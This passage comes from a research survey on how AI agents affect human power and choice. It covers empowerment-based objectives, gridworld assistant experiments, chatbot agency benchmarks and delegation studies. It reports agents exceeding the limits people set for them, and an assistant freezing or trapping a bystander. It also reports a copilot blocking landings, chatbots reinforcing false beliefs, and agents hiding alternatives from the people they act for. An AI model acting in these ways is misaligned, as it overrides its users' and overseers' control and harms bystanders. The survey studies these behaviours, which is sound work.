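Here *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve some other goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, "nothing" means taking no action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula penalizes gains as well as losses, it discourages an agent from collecting power that it doesn't need for its job.

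Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed a related method that considers what other people and agents can achieve. Suppose an exclusive contract with a hotel is worth 10 to the organiser's agent but reduces what two other organisers can achieve, one by 3 and the other by 5. If the agent weights their losses the same as its own gain, the contract is still worth 2. If it weights their losses twice as much, the contract is worth −6 and the agent does not sign it.

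Someone has to choose this weight and decide whose goals count. A penalty on all changes would also discourage good ones, since curing a disease changes what many people can do. Osogami notes that existing measures of this kind work only in fairly simple environments, such as small grid worlds, because they require observing the state of the world. An agent that looks only one week ahead will also miss the harm to a rival organiser who needs the hotel in six months.

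### Making human power the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making people's power the agent's objective. Their measure is based on how well each person could pursue many possible goals, allowing for human mistakes and social norms. It then combines the results, giving more weight to people with little power. For example, a measure that counts doublings would add 1 when someone goes from two achievable goals to four, but only 0.03 when someone goes from 100 to 102.

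The agent maximises this measure "softly", meaning it usually prefers better-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the best one. This should reduce the risk that it picks an action whose score is high only because of an error in its model. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that such an objective could be safer than giving an agent an ordinary goal. Other researchers have trained agents on simpler measures of human empowerment.

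An agent that aims to keep people's options open doesn't need to know what they want, so it has less reason to overrule them for their own good. But people often choose to give up options, for instance by marrying or signing a lease, and the agent may discourage such choices. Its designers would also have to assign numerical weights to different people's power, which is a political decision.

The agent also needs a world model that predicts how people will behave over long periods, but evidence on forecasting suggests that such predictions soon become unreliable. If the agent could make them reliably, it would itself be a long-term planning agent of the kind that Cohen and colleagues want to ban. An agent that could predict only a week ahead might take over any chore that would free someone's afternoon, without accounting for the skills that person was losing.

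## Experiments and usage studies on AI and human choice

The simplest tests of these arguments use small simulated worlds, where researchers can count exactly what a person can still do. Most of these tests measure *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

### Empowerment in a corridor and in a room

*Empowerment* (2013) defines the quantity as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a sender can get through a channel. Here the person sends information by acting, and the world is the channel. For a sequence *A* of *T* actions that starts in state *s* and ends in state *S*, empowerment is the largest possible value of

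H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the final state is to someone who doesn't know the actions, and the second is how uncertain it is to someone who does. The difference is how much the actions determine. Taking the largest value over all ways of choosing actions means that empowerment measures what a person could do, whatever she usually does.

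*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that if each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Suppose she takes three steps on a grid, and at each step she can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. If she walks into a wall, she stays where she is.

| Starting position | Squares she can reach | Empowerment |
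|---|---|---|
| Dead end of a corridor | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| Middle of a large room | 25 | 4.64 bits |

Each extra bit of empowerment doubles the number of outcomes she can choose from. Outcomes she can't control don't count, so if a moving floor carried her to a random square whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero.

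The result also depends on the number of steps. If the corridor has a door four steps away, locking it doesn't change her three-step empowerment, even if the door leads to the rest of the building. An assistant that protects only three-step empowerment has no reason to leave the door unlocked. The measure treats all squares as equally valuable, although she may care about only one.

### Helping people without knowing their goal

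In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing what she wanted. They first tested this on a grid where a simulated person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the person's goal from her movements.

When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, the goal-guessing assistant always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, and to 50% when it considered every square a possible goal. Sometimes it put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new clues, so nothing changed. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average instead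 of 2.6.

The trial with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people shared control with a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. They played 50 games with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also earned a reward for empowerment, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot.

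Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow for a live game, so the copilot instead used the spread of the craft's final positions in ten random simulated futures. It learned to keep the craft steady. Participants rated their control higher with this copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said they had less control over sideways movement.

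When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. An agent that protects people's options can therefore stop them from using those options.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Du and colleagues studied assistants with only one person in the environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) adds a bystander. The experiments use 400 randomly generated layouts of walls and movable boxes on a 5×5 grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one whenever they reach it. The assistant is trained either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. In both cases, its reward leaves out the bystander.

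The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced her position three steps later and summed this over a 50-step run. They then compared this total with that for an assistant acting at random. Each row of the table shows how many times out of 100 layouts the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with the random one.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
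|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the differences between the two kinds of training could be due to chance. The kind of training mattered much more when the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The empowerment assistant expected her to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

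In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never freed her, because that would not have helped the user. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let her out. Some of the measured losses are therefore failures to help, which people may judge differently from active obstruction.

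The paper's definition also counts any loss of influence, however small. If the researchers applied it literally, an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could still show a loss in about half of the layouts. Several of the rates are close to half, but the 96% rate is far too high to be explained this way.

A simple remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's influence. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The empowerment measure covers only three steps, so these experiments can't show whether an assistant that looked further ahead would do more or less harm.

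### Tests of chatbots

Chatbots can influence how people make decisions. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they consider supportive of human agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action.

| Behaviour | What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for important missing information | 24.2% |
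| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Help a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become, for example, the user's romantic partner | 33.0% |

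For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible user messages, and the researchers used automatic filters to select 500 good and varied ones. OpenAI's o3 scored the responses, starting at ten and deducting points for each fault on a list.

Developers differed most on social boundaries, but their scores also varied widely on important decisions, where Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. On value manipulation, however, Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, and Meta's highest, at 56.2%. Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5 and three other recent models scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10%. But Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7%.

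To check o3's scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. An individual's agreement with the other people's average score was only 0.32, so people disagree about which responses support agency. Three other AI judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as o3.

In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the model to decide something for her, such as whether to quit her job, and promises to act on the answer. The typical model hesitated, then made a recommendation. A low score here shows that a model readily gives advice, which the user can still ignore. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank models. They also expect some effects on agency to appear only over many conversations, but each test is a single message.

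### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, covered 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. This is quite different from empowerment measured in bits. A prisoner has little empowerment in bits because she can reach very few places, but she is not situationally disempowered if she understands her situation and judges and acts according to her own values.

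A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion, or the user might hand over decisions in many parts of their life.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

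Moderate cases were more common. The study analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, 7,883 for distorted value judgements and 7,200 for distorted beliefs. If those are all the cases in the sample, the rates are about 0.9%, 0.5% and 0.5%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

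Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, feeling that the words weren't their own. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude.

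These ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale, because a rater who always chose "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their results as precise.

To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. But the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will rate a conversation to complain about one, so personal conversations will make up more of the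 sample.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a model only to earn good ratings might therefore encourage conversations with disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 artificial conversations, selecting the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

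The study measures potential for harm in single conversations. It didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it doesn't measure lasting loss of choice. It also excludes most loss of skill, which is central to the argument about gradual disempowerment. The conference organiser who gradually hands her work to an agent could lose her skills without any single conversation looking worrying.

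### Accepting an AI's answer or plan

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" to mean basing an important decision on an AI's recommendation with little checking, comparison of alternatives or thought. It notes that most studies measure what people intend to do or report having done, and few observe how much people rely on AI in important decisions. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

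In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. (The answer is five minutes.) Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions, assigned at random, to answer correctly or incorrectly.

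In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants solving puzzles accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning. Because they varied the chatbot's accuracy at random, they could separate the effect of accuracy from differences between participants. But each puzzle has one right answer, so the experiments can't show whether people consider fewer alternatives when several would be reasonable.

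An agent's written plan gives people more to examine. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study with 248 participants, an agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for a task such as booking a flight, and people could edit it before the agent carried it out in a simulation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that the quality of the plan and people's involvement in carrying it out both affected how much they trusted the agent and how well they and the agent performed together. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably write more convincing plans, whether the plans are good or bad.

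*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) measured the range of choices more directly. People chose from lists of 150 options, such as films, and AI agents chose for them from the same lists. Using agents made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. But people's own choices were less diverse than a random selection, so some of this narrowing happens without AI.

An agent can also drop alternatives before anyone sees them. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents looked for businesses on a customer's behalf. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, even when the search returned many more, and they tended to accept early offers. Longer lists of businesses led to worse choices. An organiser who asked such an agent to find a caterer might see one reasonable quote and never learn that the agent had ignored 20 other caterers.

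*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) studies whether people limit their own choices when they believe that an AI can predict them. It uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box always contains a small sum, and a second box contains a large sum only if a predictor expected the player to leave the first box. The experiments compared AI predictions with random ones. A player who trusts the predictor may give up the guaranteed money, which is a mistake if the predictor has no skill. Philosophers disagree about the right choice if the predictor is skilled.

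### Agents with real authority

In 2026 some long-running agents went beyond the limits people had set for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use of one model, and that the company paused access until it had stronger safeguards.

None of the experiments above gave a strong long-range planner real authority over people. The negotiation games in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had one element of such authority, because people who let an AI delegate make and accept offers for them could not veto its decisions. But using the delegate was optional, and its authority ended with the game. The agent in Anthropic's office shop set real prices, but its customers could buy their drinks elsewhere.

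A more direct test might put an agent in charge of budgets and schedules at some offices for a year while human managers ran others. Researchers could count the requests the agent and the managers each refused, ask staff what alternatives they knew of, and then remove the agent to see whether people could still do the work. Staff would need a way to overrule the agent during the trial, which would protect them but also make its authority less realistic.
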